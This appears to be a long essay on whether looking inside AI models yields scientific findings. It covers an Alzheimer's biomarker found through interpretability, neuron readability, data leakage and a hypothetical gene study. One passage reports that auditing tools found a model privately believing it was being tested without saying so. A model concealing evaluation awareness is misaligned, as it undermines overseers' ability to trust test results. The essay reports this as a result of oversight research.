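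The memory result is a good hypothesis test because a model that remembered as people do would have failed where people fail. It counts heavily against the claim that Centaur works like a mind, but much less against the claim that Centaur can predict choices in experiments similar to those in its training data, which the first result still supports. Much of the dispute comes from switching between these two claims. Oh and Jin's argument would lead one to expect this, since accuracy across 160 experiments shows only that Centaur's choices match people's.

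Binz and colleagues also used Centaur in a way its critics have less reason to dislike. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more trustworthy than others. A different language model produced a simple rule from the data: choose the product with more positive ratings, and follow the best expert if there is a tie. The rule predicted choices less accurately than Centaur did. The researchers looked at the choices that Centaur got right and the rule got wrong, and found people siding with the best expert even when the other product had more positive ratings. They changed the rule to weigh both considerations, and it then predicted choices about as accurately as Centaur.

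The new rule is short enough to reason with, and psychologists can test it without examining Centaur's internals. They could change how trustworthy the best expert is and see whether people's choices shift by the amount the rule implies. Until someone does, the rule is a hypothesis about how people choose.

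## Has looking inside models produced scientific findings?

Some researchers have learned something from opaque models without examining most of their internals. Those who improved the rule about product choices compared predictions and never examined Centaur's internal activity. The geophysicists who studied aftershocks also worked from their network's predictions. The knot theorists used their network's gradients, but only to find out which inputs mattered.

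So to show that scientists gain from looking inside a model, a useful finding should come from the model's internal activity, and someone should check it against evidence the model didn't produce. Ideally, a method that takes less work would have missed it. A recent case from medicine meets some of these conditions better than it meets others.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release DNA into the blood in short fragments, many of which carry methyl groups, small chemical tags that help control which genes are active. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 1.9 trillion tokens, each representing one letter of DNA or a methyl group. The developers report in *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* that the model can help detect Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease with high accuracy.

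To detect Alzheimer's, they trained a classifier on Pleiades's internal representations of blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis. The samples held more than 30 billion DNA fragments, so they used only those from regions of the genome where methylation differs between relevant cell types. The classifier combined the fragments within each region, then combined the regions into one prediction per person. They couldn't tell from its accuracy which property of the fragments it relied on.

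*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the interpretability company Goodfire then examined the classifier's internals. Probes on the last layer accurately predicted a fragment's methylation and length, but were less accurate at predicting where in the genome it came from. Because probes can't show whether the classifier uses this information, the researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder and used gradients to estimate how much each of its features contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length. This surprised the researchers because earlier work had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length.

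Fragment length could plausibly carry information about disease, because it reflects how the cell packed its DNA and how it died. DNA in a cell winds around clusters of proteins called nucleosomes, with about 147 base pairs around each core and 167 when the linking stretch is included. The researchers found that Pleiades arranges fragments by length along a U-shaped curve, and that 167 stands out on it. However, they describe 167 as a point of minimum curvature in one passage and as a peak in another, so this result is hard to interpret.

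Their next step was more convincing. They built a much simpler classifier, a logistic regression, that used measured fragment lengths and didn't need Pleiades at all. Seven summaries of length in each of 354 regions gave 2,478 candidate features. They resampled the training data 100 times and kept the 11 features that the selection procedure chose in at least 90 of the samples. They did the same with methylation and with estimates of which cell types the fragments came from, then tested the classifiers on 25 people from a separate cohort called OPTIMA:

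| What the simple classifier used | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

### How strong is the evidence about fragment length?

The check was largely independent of the model. Pleiades influenced the choice of some length thresholds, but any sequencing laboratory could measure the simple classifier's inputs, and the classifier was tested on people from a different cohort. If the nine features had been an artefact of the autoencoder, there would be little reason to expect fragment length to predict the disease in that cohort.

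But 25 people is a very small sample. If 12 of them had Alzheimer's, moving one patient from below every control to above every control in the classifier's ranking would raise the AUC by 1/12, or about 0.08. Three such patients would more than account for the gap between fragment length and methylation. The two confidence intervals also overlap, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, because both classifiers were tested on the same 25 people and a direct test of the difference would be more sensitive. Goodfire acknowledges that the intervals are wide and says it is validating the results in larger cohorts.

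With so few people, some of the other results are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers describe the three kinds of feature as additive because the combined classifier scored 0.84, but a gain of 0.06 could easily be chance. Their final classifier scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, and they suggest that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. Differences in how laboratories collected and processed the blood could also have lowered the score.

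Age is another concern. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* reports data from 1,446 individuals showing that the sizes of DNA fragments in the blood change with age. Patients and controls in the Alzheimer's training data were well matched for age and sex, so age probably doesn't explain what the classifier learned. It could still affect the test score if the OPTIMA patients and controls differed in age.

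The researchers also found that some of the informative regions lie near genes with a known or plausible connection to Alzheimer's. But they had started with regions that distinguish cell types relevant to the disease, so some were likely to be near such genes anyway. A comparison with the regions the procedure rejected would show whether the informative regions are near such genes more often.

All of this evidence concerns prediction. Goodfire says that fragment length might track the disease itself or only something that accompanies it, and that finding out would take experiments. For now, the result is a weakly supported predictive claim and a hypothesis that a laboratory could test.

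### What did opening the model add?

The probes could read methylation accurately, but a classifier based on methylation alone did barely better than guessing on the new cohort. (The interval runs up to 0.79, so a larger test might show a better result.) Someone who had stopped after the probes would have had two promising signals and would probably have followed the earlier literature and picked methylation. The autoencoder and the gradients gave the researchers a reason to try fragment length first.

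The researchers might have reached the same conclusion without an autoencoder by retraining the classifier twice, once with every fragment trimmed to a common length and once with the methyl groups removed instead. They would have reached it if accuracy collapsed in the first case and hardly changed in the second. They could even have skipped Pleiades and compared the three simple classifiers directly. Researchers already actively study fragment length for early cancer detection, so somebody could have thought of trying it for Alzheimer's.

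But nobody had explored it systematically, and afterwards it is much easier to list experiments that would have worked. Goodfire describes the contribution as "hypothesis triage", meaning that interpretability helped the researchers decide what to test first, which seems about right. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* also calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks). Whether it was the first depends on what counts as reverse-engineering, and it is too early to call a result based on 25 people "major".

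The same page describes another project, in which a model predicts whether genetic variants cause disease. It reports state-of-the-art accuracy on 839,000 variants from ClinVar, a public database where laboratories record their judgements of variants, and offers "interpretable predictions" for all 4.2 million variants in ClinVar. The accuracy score is good evidence for the predictions but no evidence for the accompanying explanations, because it would be the same if every explanation were wrong. To check an explanation, a biologist would have to measure what the variant does in a cell.

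### Teaching concepts to chess players

The aim with AlphaZero was to extract knowledge from the network and teach it to people. According to Newsroom America, Been Kim's approach draws on a concept from teaching, the "zone of proximal development", which covers what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. The chess grandmasters therefore got puzzles instead of verbal explanations.

The players' improvement on the puzzles is evidence that they learned something, but how much it shows depends on how the right answers are decided. If a move counts as correct because AlphaZero would play it, the players learned to predict AlphaZero. That is sensible in chess, where AlphaZero is undoubtedly strong and anyone can test an idea by playing games with it, but it would be a poor way to learn biology from a model that might be wrong. The improvement would also be stronger evidence if players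 who practised on ordinary puzzles improved less.

Newsroom America notes that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, though some fields might be able to create one. For example, a biochemist could guess which of two mutations makes a protein less stable, study examples that a model identifies as informative, and then guess again on new proteins. Checking the guesses against laboratory measurements, rather than the model's predictions, would test whether the biochemist had learned something true about proteins.

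A harder problem is that scientists would probably be unhappy with a method they couldn't explain to their colleagues. Unlike a chess grandmaster, who can play a move on intuition, a biochemist with a good intuition has to persuade other people, although a long record of correct guesses would at least give those people a reason to listen.

### The case for studying the whole mechanism

Fragment length explains a lot about one classifier, but it's only one fact about a model with 7 billion parameters. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should aim for much more. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the parts inside a trained network do and how they work together to produce its behaviour.

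Kästner and Crook contrast this with what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which people pick an explanation method to suit each situation. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear formula to a model's behaviour around a single case, which can help someone judge which of two classifiers is better. Other methods identify what a person would have needed to change to get a different decision. Kästner and Crook accept that these methods are useful, but they object that the methods don't show how the model's internal structure turns inputs into outputs, or what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation, and that adding more of them wouldn't help.

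Kästner and Crook propose that researchers study large networks as biologists study organisms. Researchers would look for patterns in a network's activity, break its behaviour down into functions, find the parts that carry out each function, and intervene on those parts to check. They would use ablation to test a proposed organisation of the network. This takes far more time and labour than running an off-the-shelf method, but Kästner and Crook expect it to give better predictions of what the network will do and more precise control over it.

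One example is CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text from the internet. If someone sticks a label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A feature attribution can highlight the label, but it doesn't explain why CLIP relies on the label and ignores the fruit. Researchers who looked inside the network found neurons that respond both to a thing and to its written name. Knowing about these neurons lets us predict that labels will also make CLIP misclassify many other objects.

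A tester who had thought of sticking labels on fruit would have found the problem without knowing about any neurons, but there are too many possible inputs for testers to think of everything. Even a 10-by-10 image with only black and white pixels has $2^{100}$ versions, or about $10^{30}$, so testers need some way to decide which tests to run. This is the best part of the argument, and it applies to scientific models too. It took a lot of retraining to find out that FourCastNet underestimates unprecedented cyclones, and forecasters would have liked to learn this without it.

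Studying CLIP's neurons taught researchers something about CLIP, though, and nothing about apples or phones. That is enough for Kästner and Crook's purposes, since they are mainly concerned with safety and regulation, where people want to understand the model itself.

### Can people understand what networks learn?

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets a standard for such work called *explanatory faithfulness*. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if it also matches the model's intermediate steps. For the inputs in question, the activity $s_i$ that the explanation implies at each layer $i$ should be close to the model's actual activity $x_i$.

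When both switches are up, both hallway networks output 0, but the hidden values are 2 and 1 in the network that counts and 0 and 0 in the network that takes differences. A description of counting is therefore behaviourally faithful to both networks but explanatorily faithful only to the first. Scores that only compare a circuit's outputs with those of the model measure behavioural faithfulness, so they can't tell the two networks apart.

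Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable unless people can understand the algorithms a network learns when it generalises (does well on data it hasn't seen). They call this assumption the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* and present it as a conjecture.

We have reason to expect networks to contain something worth explaining. A network generalises by picking up regularities in its training data, and regularities make data compressible. For example, someone who knows the equation for an ideal pendulum and its starting position can reproduce every later position without storing any of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think explanations also work by compression, so a network that generalises should have learned something an explanation could use.

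A compressed description may still be no use to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which compresses a document, but reading it doesn't obviously help anyone understand the document better. The image networks that Lillicrap and Kording discuss were still unreadable after researchers shrank them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also allow that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics", and an accurate account of those might be long and teach scientists little.

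Scientists may not need the full principle, however. The Alzheimer's researchers learned something from nine features without understanding most of Pleiades. Understanding some important part of a model is enough to get a candidate hypothesis from it. The full principle matters much more for predicting how a network will behave in untested conditions, because the part nobody understands might determine its behavior there.

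Scientists can also use AI to build models that are meant to be scientific from the start, which might leave less to decipher. Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026), by Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl, who hold grants from the company's AI for Science programme, sets out three steps for constraining, building and interpreting models. Interpretation is a separate step, under the heading "Lost in translation", so they evidently expect even a well-built model to need interpreting.

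### Two leading teams change course

By the end of 2026, two of the best-known interpretability teams no longer had explaining a network in full as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly, using empirical feedback to measure its progress.

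Anthropic's team followed a year later. According to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now prioritizes work likely to help AI safety within 18 months, and also studies what happens inside models at other levels of abstraction.

According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to obtain. But several of the two teams' reasons for the change are about urgency. Newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so their written output reveals less about them. AI systems have also misbehaved in ways that investigators need to explain. Neither team has shown that a full account is impossible, and their reasons have little to do with proteins or weather. Still, scientists who hoped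 to borrow a complete method from these teams will probably have to wait longer.

Anthropic has had more success with translating a model's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe a piece of the original model's activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Both copies get a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped its auditors find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers corroborated this with other methods.

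The training doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions. The two copies could learn a code in which "a sad poem about trains" means something else, and reconstruction would work just as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that in practice the descriptions read plausibly and became more informative as training went on. Users still have to check the important descriptions separately, as the auditors did.

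The method doesn't carry over easily to most models scientists use. Both copies must already be able to read or write sentences, which AlphaFold can't do. Someone could train a separate language model to describe AlphaFold's activity, but that model would have to learn from scratch how the activity relates to words.

### Are neurons easier to read than researchers thought?

While these teams were lowering their ambitions, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that the outlook for full understanding had improved. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposed as a working hypothesis that researchers gave up on individual neurons for bad reasons.

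Researchers had found individual neurons that each seemed to do several unrelated jobs. A famous one, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If so, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can interpret the network, and sparse autoencoders are meant to do this.

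Cammarata retrained the image network InceptionV1, one of the main sources of this evidence, to make it easier to interpret. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the network's size or training data, 99% to 100% of them were. This is good evidence that the architecture caused much of the difficulty in interpreting that layer. Neurons in smaller versions didn't mix unrelated things either, but they represented coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of cars where a larger network had several.

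The evidence for language models is less clear-cut. Cammarata's preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B treats each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. By this estimate, about 90% of these halves have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model, even by its most generous measure.

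Some of that improvement may come from a broader definition of one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The connection makes sense once pointed out, but people are good at finding connections between things they already know go together. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on where researchers set the thresholds and what they count as one thing.

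A better test of a description is whether it predicts what the neuron will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study from November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only the description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection. When the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activity with activity simulated from the description, they repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

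Writing text that drives a neuron to a new extreme is impressive, because a vague or mistaken description would be unlikely to lead to such text. The 95% figure is less impressive, because the comparison was with random text. The description "American places" would score well for a neuron that detects Colorado, since most random passages don't mention American places. Passages about Utah and Wyoming would be a harder test.

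Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in the layers they studied raised the model's average error by only 2.9%. So the model's average performance depends mostly on the strong activations, which are the easiest to describe. As with other ablations, though, a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few inputs, which might be the unusual ones that worried Kästner and Crook.

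The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes both Goodfire studies but raises a related worry. One original reason for studying mechanisms was to anticipate behaviour nobody had seen yet, including behaviour outside the training data. The writer also points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on models with unpublished architectures, though some probably do. This matters less to scientists who can download the model they want to study.

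For scientists, the bigger uncertainty is whether finding readable neurons in a language model means that a model of proteins or storms will have them too. Many of the neurons in these studies stand for things people already have words for, such as Colorado or the Titanic. A neuron in a protein model might track a property that no biologist has named. An agent could design new amino acid sequences and see which ones make the neuron fire, but it would have to describe the pattern without an existing word for it. The features in Pleiades, by contrast, were easy to recognise because the length of a piece of DNA is easy to measure.

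## What would count as insufficient understanding?

Scientists can understand a model well enough to support one claim but not another. The Alzheimer's researchers knew enough about their classifier to suggest measuring fragment length next, but not enough to say what the disease does to dying cells. The table lists what each kind of claim needs and which results should make a scientist withdraw it.

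| Claim | Evidence it needs | Results that show understanding falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive claim | Accuracy on new cases from the stated conditions, with an error range and a sensible baseline | The success vanishes when researchers remove leaked data, or a simple baseline does as well |
| Candidate hypothesis | A finding stable enough, and specific enough to the trained model, to justify the cost of a test | Equally good models give different explanations, or an untrained network gives the same one |
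| Mechanistic claim | Interventions on the phenomenon itself, including some where rival mechanisms predict different results | Manipulating the proposed cause does nothing, or predictions fail when conditions change in a way the mechanism covers |

A claim in one row can fail without undermining the claims in the others. If manipulating a proposed cause has no effect, the model may still predict well. If equally good models give different explanations, each explanation could still be true, but the models provide little reason to test one before another.

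### Gene G and the problem of leaked data

Suppose researchers at three hospitals train a network to predict whether a cancer drug will shrink a patient's tumour. They have measured the activity of 20,000 genes in tumours from 600 patients, of whom 240 responded to the drug. The network reaches an AUC of 0.88, and a feature attribution gives gene G the highest score. (This example and all its numbers are invented.)

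Before arguing about opacity, researchers should check whether data leakage inflated the 0.88 result. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines *data leakage* as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Leakage usually makes a model look better than it is. It can occur when information about the test cases influences training, or when the test cases don't represent the population the claim is about. It can also occur when the model gets an input it shouldn't have, such as a prescription for blood pressure drugs when the task is to predict high blood pressure.

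A common form of data leakage in genomics happens before training starts. Suppose the researchers used all 600 patients to pick the 100 genes most closely associated with response, and then set some patients aside for testing. Those patients had already helped to choose the genes. If all 20,000 genes varied independently and had nothing to do with the drug, the single best gene would still typically have a correlation of about 0.17 with response by chance. That correlation is weak, but a score that combined the best 100 genes would have an AUC above 0.9 on the test patients.

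The researchers can fix this by choosing the genes again using only the training patients. Suppose the AUC then falls from 0.88 to 0.75, while a simple formula using age and tumour stage gets 0.62. They still have a predictive claim, though a weaker one. If the AUC had fallen to 0.62, they would have had no evidence that gene activity added anything.

The best-documented real case of such an advantage disappearing is civil war prediction. Political scientists believed that complex models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in every paper they reviewed that made this claim, and after they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better. Anyone who had studied those models to learn why they predicted better would have been explaining an advantage that didn't exist.

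Kapoor and Narayanan's survey found leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. The running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. One review on the list found that 23 of 41 genomics papers had selected features using the training and test data together. *Tissue-aware elastic net decomposition reveals shared and lineage-specific drug response biomarkers* cites an audit that confirmed leakage in 23 of 32 drug response prediction methods. These counts don't give a rate for science as a whole, because the reviews aren't a random sample of papers.

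Careful people make this mistake too. *Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth* reports that leakage probably affected an earlier model based on gene activity in the mother's blood. The researchers admit that they unintentionally introduced leakage into their own validation study and noticed only when a reviewer pointed it out.

Finding leakage mostly requires access to the data and code rather than the network's internals, but interpretability can help when the leak comes through a single input. One American company's model for predicting sepsis used antibiotic prescriptions as an input, although doctors typically prescribe antibiotics after diagnosing sepsis. A list of the most important inputs might well have exposed that. Such a list would be much less useful if the leak were spread across a hundred genes that each seem slightly more predictive than they are.

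### Using the model to screen patients

Before using the model in the same three hospitals, the researchers stop changing it and test it on the next 500 patients who receive the drug, 200 of whom respond. The AUC is 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.70 to 0.80. The model selects half the patients as likely responders, and 58% of them respond, compared with 22% of the rest. This is good evidence that the model can sort patients by their response in these hospitals, even if nobody knows what gene G does or whether the model uses it.

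The claim applies only to the conditions tested. *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval* argues that researchers have to split their data to fit the intended use. *SynVerse*, for example, tested models that predict how well pairs of drugs work together, and none was significantly better than the baseline on cell types absent from the training data. If the gene G model scored 0.57 at a fourth hospital, it would be a mistake to use it there, but the claim about the first three would still hold.

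Accurately predicting who will respond to the drug isn't enough to decide who should get it, because every patient in the data received it. The patients the model selects might have done just as well on the standard treatment. Suppose a trial randomly assigns selected patients to one drug or the other, and 58% respond to the new drug and 55% to the standard one. The model would be selecting patients whose tumours are easy to shrink, and screening with it would achieve little. If only 35% responded to the standard drug, the case for screening would be much stronger, though the hospitals would also want to know how unselected patients do on each drug. They could learn all this without examining the model's internals, but they would need an experiment on patients as well as a test of the model's predictions.

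### Proposing gene G for study

A high attribution score from one network is a weak reason to study a gene, because attributions often differ between equally accurate models. So the researchers train 50 models of several classes, all about equally accurate, and gene G is among the ten most important genes in 41 of them. They also run the attribution on 100 untrained networks, and G is in the top ten in two. Together, these results seem enough to propose G for study.

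If G had made the top ten in only 9 of the 50 models, the researchers would have little reason to choose it over dozens of other genes. If it had made the top ten in 60 of the 100 untrained networks, its score would probably reflect something about the measurements, such as unusually large readings, rather than anything the models had learned about the drug. The researchers should also look for genes that are nearly always active when G is. If gene H is one, some models will rely on H instead, and proposing both would be sensible.

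*Explanation Multiplicity* offers a formal version of this check for claims based on a model's circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) proposes that researchers list every combination of analytic choices that a competent analyst could defend, run all $N$ of them, and count how many, $n_c$, lead to each conclusion $c$. They accept the most common conclusion only if its share,

$$\pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N},$$

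is at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the share of disagreement they will tolerate. Suppose 31 of 40 defensible analyses rank G first. Then $\pi^*$ is 0.775, which fails if researchers tolerate only 10% disagreement.

That standard would be too strict for a hypothesis. The proposal concerns claims that companies file with regulators, and a laboratory can accept much weaker evidence if the next test takes little extra work. A team that can switch off 200 genes in a single experiment should include G even if it ranked first in only a third of the analyses, but a team planning to spend two years on G alone would want stronger evidence.

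### Claiming that gene G causes the response

To test whether G affects the response, biologists can switch it off in tumour cells and add the drug:

| Cells (invented results) | Share killed by the drug |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 60% |
| G switched off | 21% |
| G switched off, then restored | 58% |
| An unrelated gene switched off | 61% |

Results like these, repeated in cells from many patients, would be strong evidence that G makes tumour cells more sensitive to the drug. The evidence would be just as strong if the biologists had chosen G at random, which fits Oh and Jin's argument that support for a mechanistic claim has to come from outside the model and its explanation. A claim about patients would need further evidence, because cells in a dish lack a liver and an immune system.

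The experiment still doesn't show how G has this effect. Suppose the biologists think G produces an enzyme that turns the drug into its active form. If they are right, giving cells the active form directly should kill about the same share of cells with and without G. If it still killed 60% of normal cells and only 21% of cells without G, they would have to give up that explanation, although G would still be a cause.

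If switching G off had left 59% of the cells dying, G would probably be only a marker, though the biologists would first need to check that no other gene had taken over its function. Redundancy causes the same problem for ablation in neural networks. G might sit next to the real cause on a chromosome, so that tumours tend to gain or lose both together. The hospitals could keep using the model whether G was a cause or only a marker.

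The researchers can separately test whether the model itself has learned the mechanism. Once they have checked that the model works on unedited cells, they can give it the gene activity of cells without G. If it has learned the mechanism, it should predict a much weaker response. If its prediction hardly changes, it is probably relying on genes that are usually active when G is. It could then be good at picking patients but useless for predicting what happens when a second drug blocks G.

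### Where the rival thresholds differ

Applied to gene G, the main positions come out roughly like this:

| Position | Screening in the same hospitals | Proposing G for study | Claiming that G causes the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliabilist | Tests on new patients, and preferably a trial | A good record on new patients | Experiments on G |
| Mechanist | The same, and knowledge of how and why the model fails | A faithful account of how the model uses G | Experiments on G, and an account of the steps from G to cell death |
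| Purpose decides | Whatever lets doctors use the model safely | Enough to justify the cost of the next test | Enough for what people will do with the claim |

They all want experiments before anyone claims that G is a cause, so most of the disagreement is about screening.

*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) takes the third position for medicine, that opacity is a problem when it gets in the way of something people are trying to do. Grote names two such aims in the clinic: making sure a model works beyond its training conditions and helping doctors make good decisions with models. A doctor who doesn't know what a prediction depends on can't easily tell when to overrule it. This is a gap in the reliabilist's case, because an AUC of 0.75 doesn't show which patients the model gets wrong.

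Grote also complains that reliabilists haven't said how reliable a model must be. Under Durán and Jongsma's formal definition, a reliable model is more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a slight improvement on a poor model would count. This criticism seems fair. Whether 0.75 is good enough for gene G depends on what happens to the 22% of unselected patients who would have responded, and a reliabilist can't answer that without considering the purpose.

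Gambhir and colleagues turn the idea into a rule for physicists. Before explaining a model, they should write down what they will do with the result, including what would make them trust the model less or discard it. If no result would change any decision, they should ask whether they need an explanation at all. Deciding beforehand is meant to avoid confirmation bias. A team that sees gene G at the top of the list and then remembers reading that G affects drug uptake will find the explanation convincing, but it might have found a reason to accept gene H just as easily.

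Purposes determine how much evidence people should want before acting on the claim that G causes the response, but not whether the claim is true. Purposes also change, as when a hospital buys a model for one group of patients and within a year is using it on another.

### Aspirin and other drugs that worked first

The philosopher Alex John London, whose argument Grote discusses, thinks a medical model's opacity shouldn't count against it if a proper evaluation, preferably a randomised trial, shows that the model benefits patients. He would judge models by the standard applied to drugs such as aspirin. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors had good reason to use it for about seventy years before anyone could explain how it worked. In 1971, the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and inflammation.

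This is a strong argument about screening. It even shows that people can establish a cause without knowing the mechanism, as they did with aspirin and pain relief. But doctors learned that aspirin relieves pain by giving it to people, which is an intervention. A model trained on patients' records only has data on which genes were active in the people who responded. The equivalent intervention would be switching G off and on, so the aspirin precedent doesn't justify calling G a cause just because a model relies on it.

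Before Vane, people knew that aspirin cured headaches but could not have said how. Once chemists knew which enzyme it acts on, they could look for other drugs that act on the same one.

Grote replies to London that test results carry over less well for models than for drugs. People often assume that a drug's average effect in a trial will hold in ordinary practice, at least if the trial included the right groups of patients. But a model can perform much worse at another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during training, but couldn't grade many of the images at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting.

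The difference is probably one of degree, and Grote acknowledges that philosophers also dispute how far drug trials generalise. A reliabilist could require a new test at each hospital. That would be expensive, and hospitals often change their equipment, so knowing what a model relies on would help them decide which changes call for another test. But no claim about the three original hospitals would require interpretability.

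### Three meanings of "interpretable"

People who ask for an interpretable model may want quite different things. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, object to the common habit of calling a model interpretable because its formula is short. Their example is a beam fixed at one end, with a force $F$ pushing on the other. Suppose a program fits the movement of the free end, $u$, with

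$$u = \lambda_1 F - \lambda_2 F^2,$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are positive numbers. An engineer recognises the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the beam getting stiffer as it bends. The engineer can also see that the formula must fail for large forces, because it implies that beyond $F = \lambda_1/2\lambda_2$, pushing harder moves the beam less. Now let $F$ be hours of study and $u$ a test score. The formula is as short as before, but nobody can say what the two terms stand for, or whether the downturn is a mistake.

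Rowan and Doostan define a learned model in the physical sciences as interpretable if people can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it supplies a measured component of a model that they can derive this way. A long formula for the energy stored in stretched rubber qualifies, because physicists know what that energy is and where it belongs in the theory. They think an ordinary neural network in place of the formula would also qualify. Kepler's laws, by this definition, became interpretable only when Newton derived them some 70 years later.

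As Gambhir and colleagues use the words, Kepler's short laws were interpretable from the start and lacked only explainability, which is a connection to existing knowledge. Rowan and Doostan use "interpretability" to mean something much closer to that connection than to simple structure. For Grote, a model is interpretable enough if it helps people achieve their clinical aims.

Suppose someone reduces the gene G network to a formula with three genes. Gambhir and colleagues could call it interpretable at once. Judging by the beam example, Rowan and Doostan would wait until biologists could say what the three genes do to the drug. Grote would ask whether the formula helps doctors notice bad predictions. Someone who reads that the model is "interpretable" and concludes that biologists know how the drug works has confused Gambhir and colleagues' sense of the word with Rowan and Doostan's.

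Rowan and Doostan's definition is the most useful one for mechanistic claims, but it has the odd consequence, which they accept, that a new basic principle can't be interpretable, because there is nothing more basic to derive it from. Gambhir and colleagues, who require a discovery to be highly explainable, face a similar difficulty. They imagine a program that finds an extra term in Newton's law of gravity. A physicist of Newton's day couldn't tell from existing knowledge alone whether the program was wrong or the theory was incomplete. Rejecting an unfamiliar result at that stage would be a mistake. Kepler's laws were useful throughout those 70 years, and as Rowan and Doostan say, such results can prompt a search for the mechanism.

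Grote's preferred models show that interpretability can also come with lower accuracy. One network for reading mammograms compares each new image with typical examples, which it learned with the help of regions that radiologists had marked. Its AUC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote says this comes close to the radiologists, but the gap could mean many missed or falsely suspected cancers. It is also unclear how a network that didn't have to compare images with typical examples would have done on the same images.

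### What published standards require

Journals and referees can already draw on detailed standards for predictive claims. In the most general of them, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *REFORMS*, set out a checklist of 32 items for research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Nineteen researchers from computer science, medicine, the social sciences and other fields agreed on it. Among other things, authors have to:

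- name the population the claim is about, and justify treating the data as representative of it;
- compare the model with appropriate baselines;
- show that no test data influenced training, that they dealt with duplicates and related cases, and that every input is legitimate;
- report how uncertain the results are;
- give evidence that the findings hold beyond the sample, and say where they don't expect them to hold.

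For gene G, the researchers would have revealed how they chose their genes if they had answered honestly about test data, and they would have had to say under the last item that they had tested only three hospitals.

The checklist doesn't require interpretability. In their guidance on justifying the choice of model, Kapoor and colleagues say that a model for clinical decisions may need to be interpretable, and that experts still disagree about when and how. A paper could therefore satisfy every item with a completely opaque model, which is reasonable for predictive claims. Kapoor and colleagues exclude traditional explanatory modelling from the checklist's scope, and say the checklist may be less useful than direct verification when a laboratory can easily check the result, as it often can with a candidate hypothesis.

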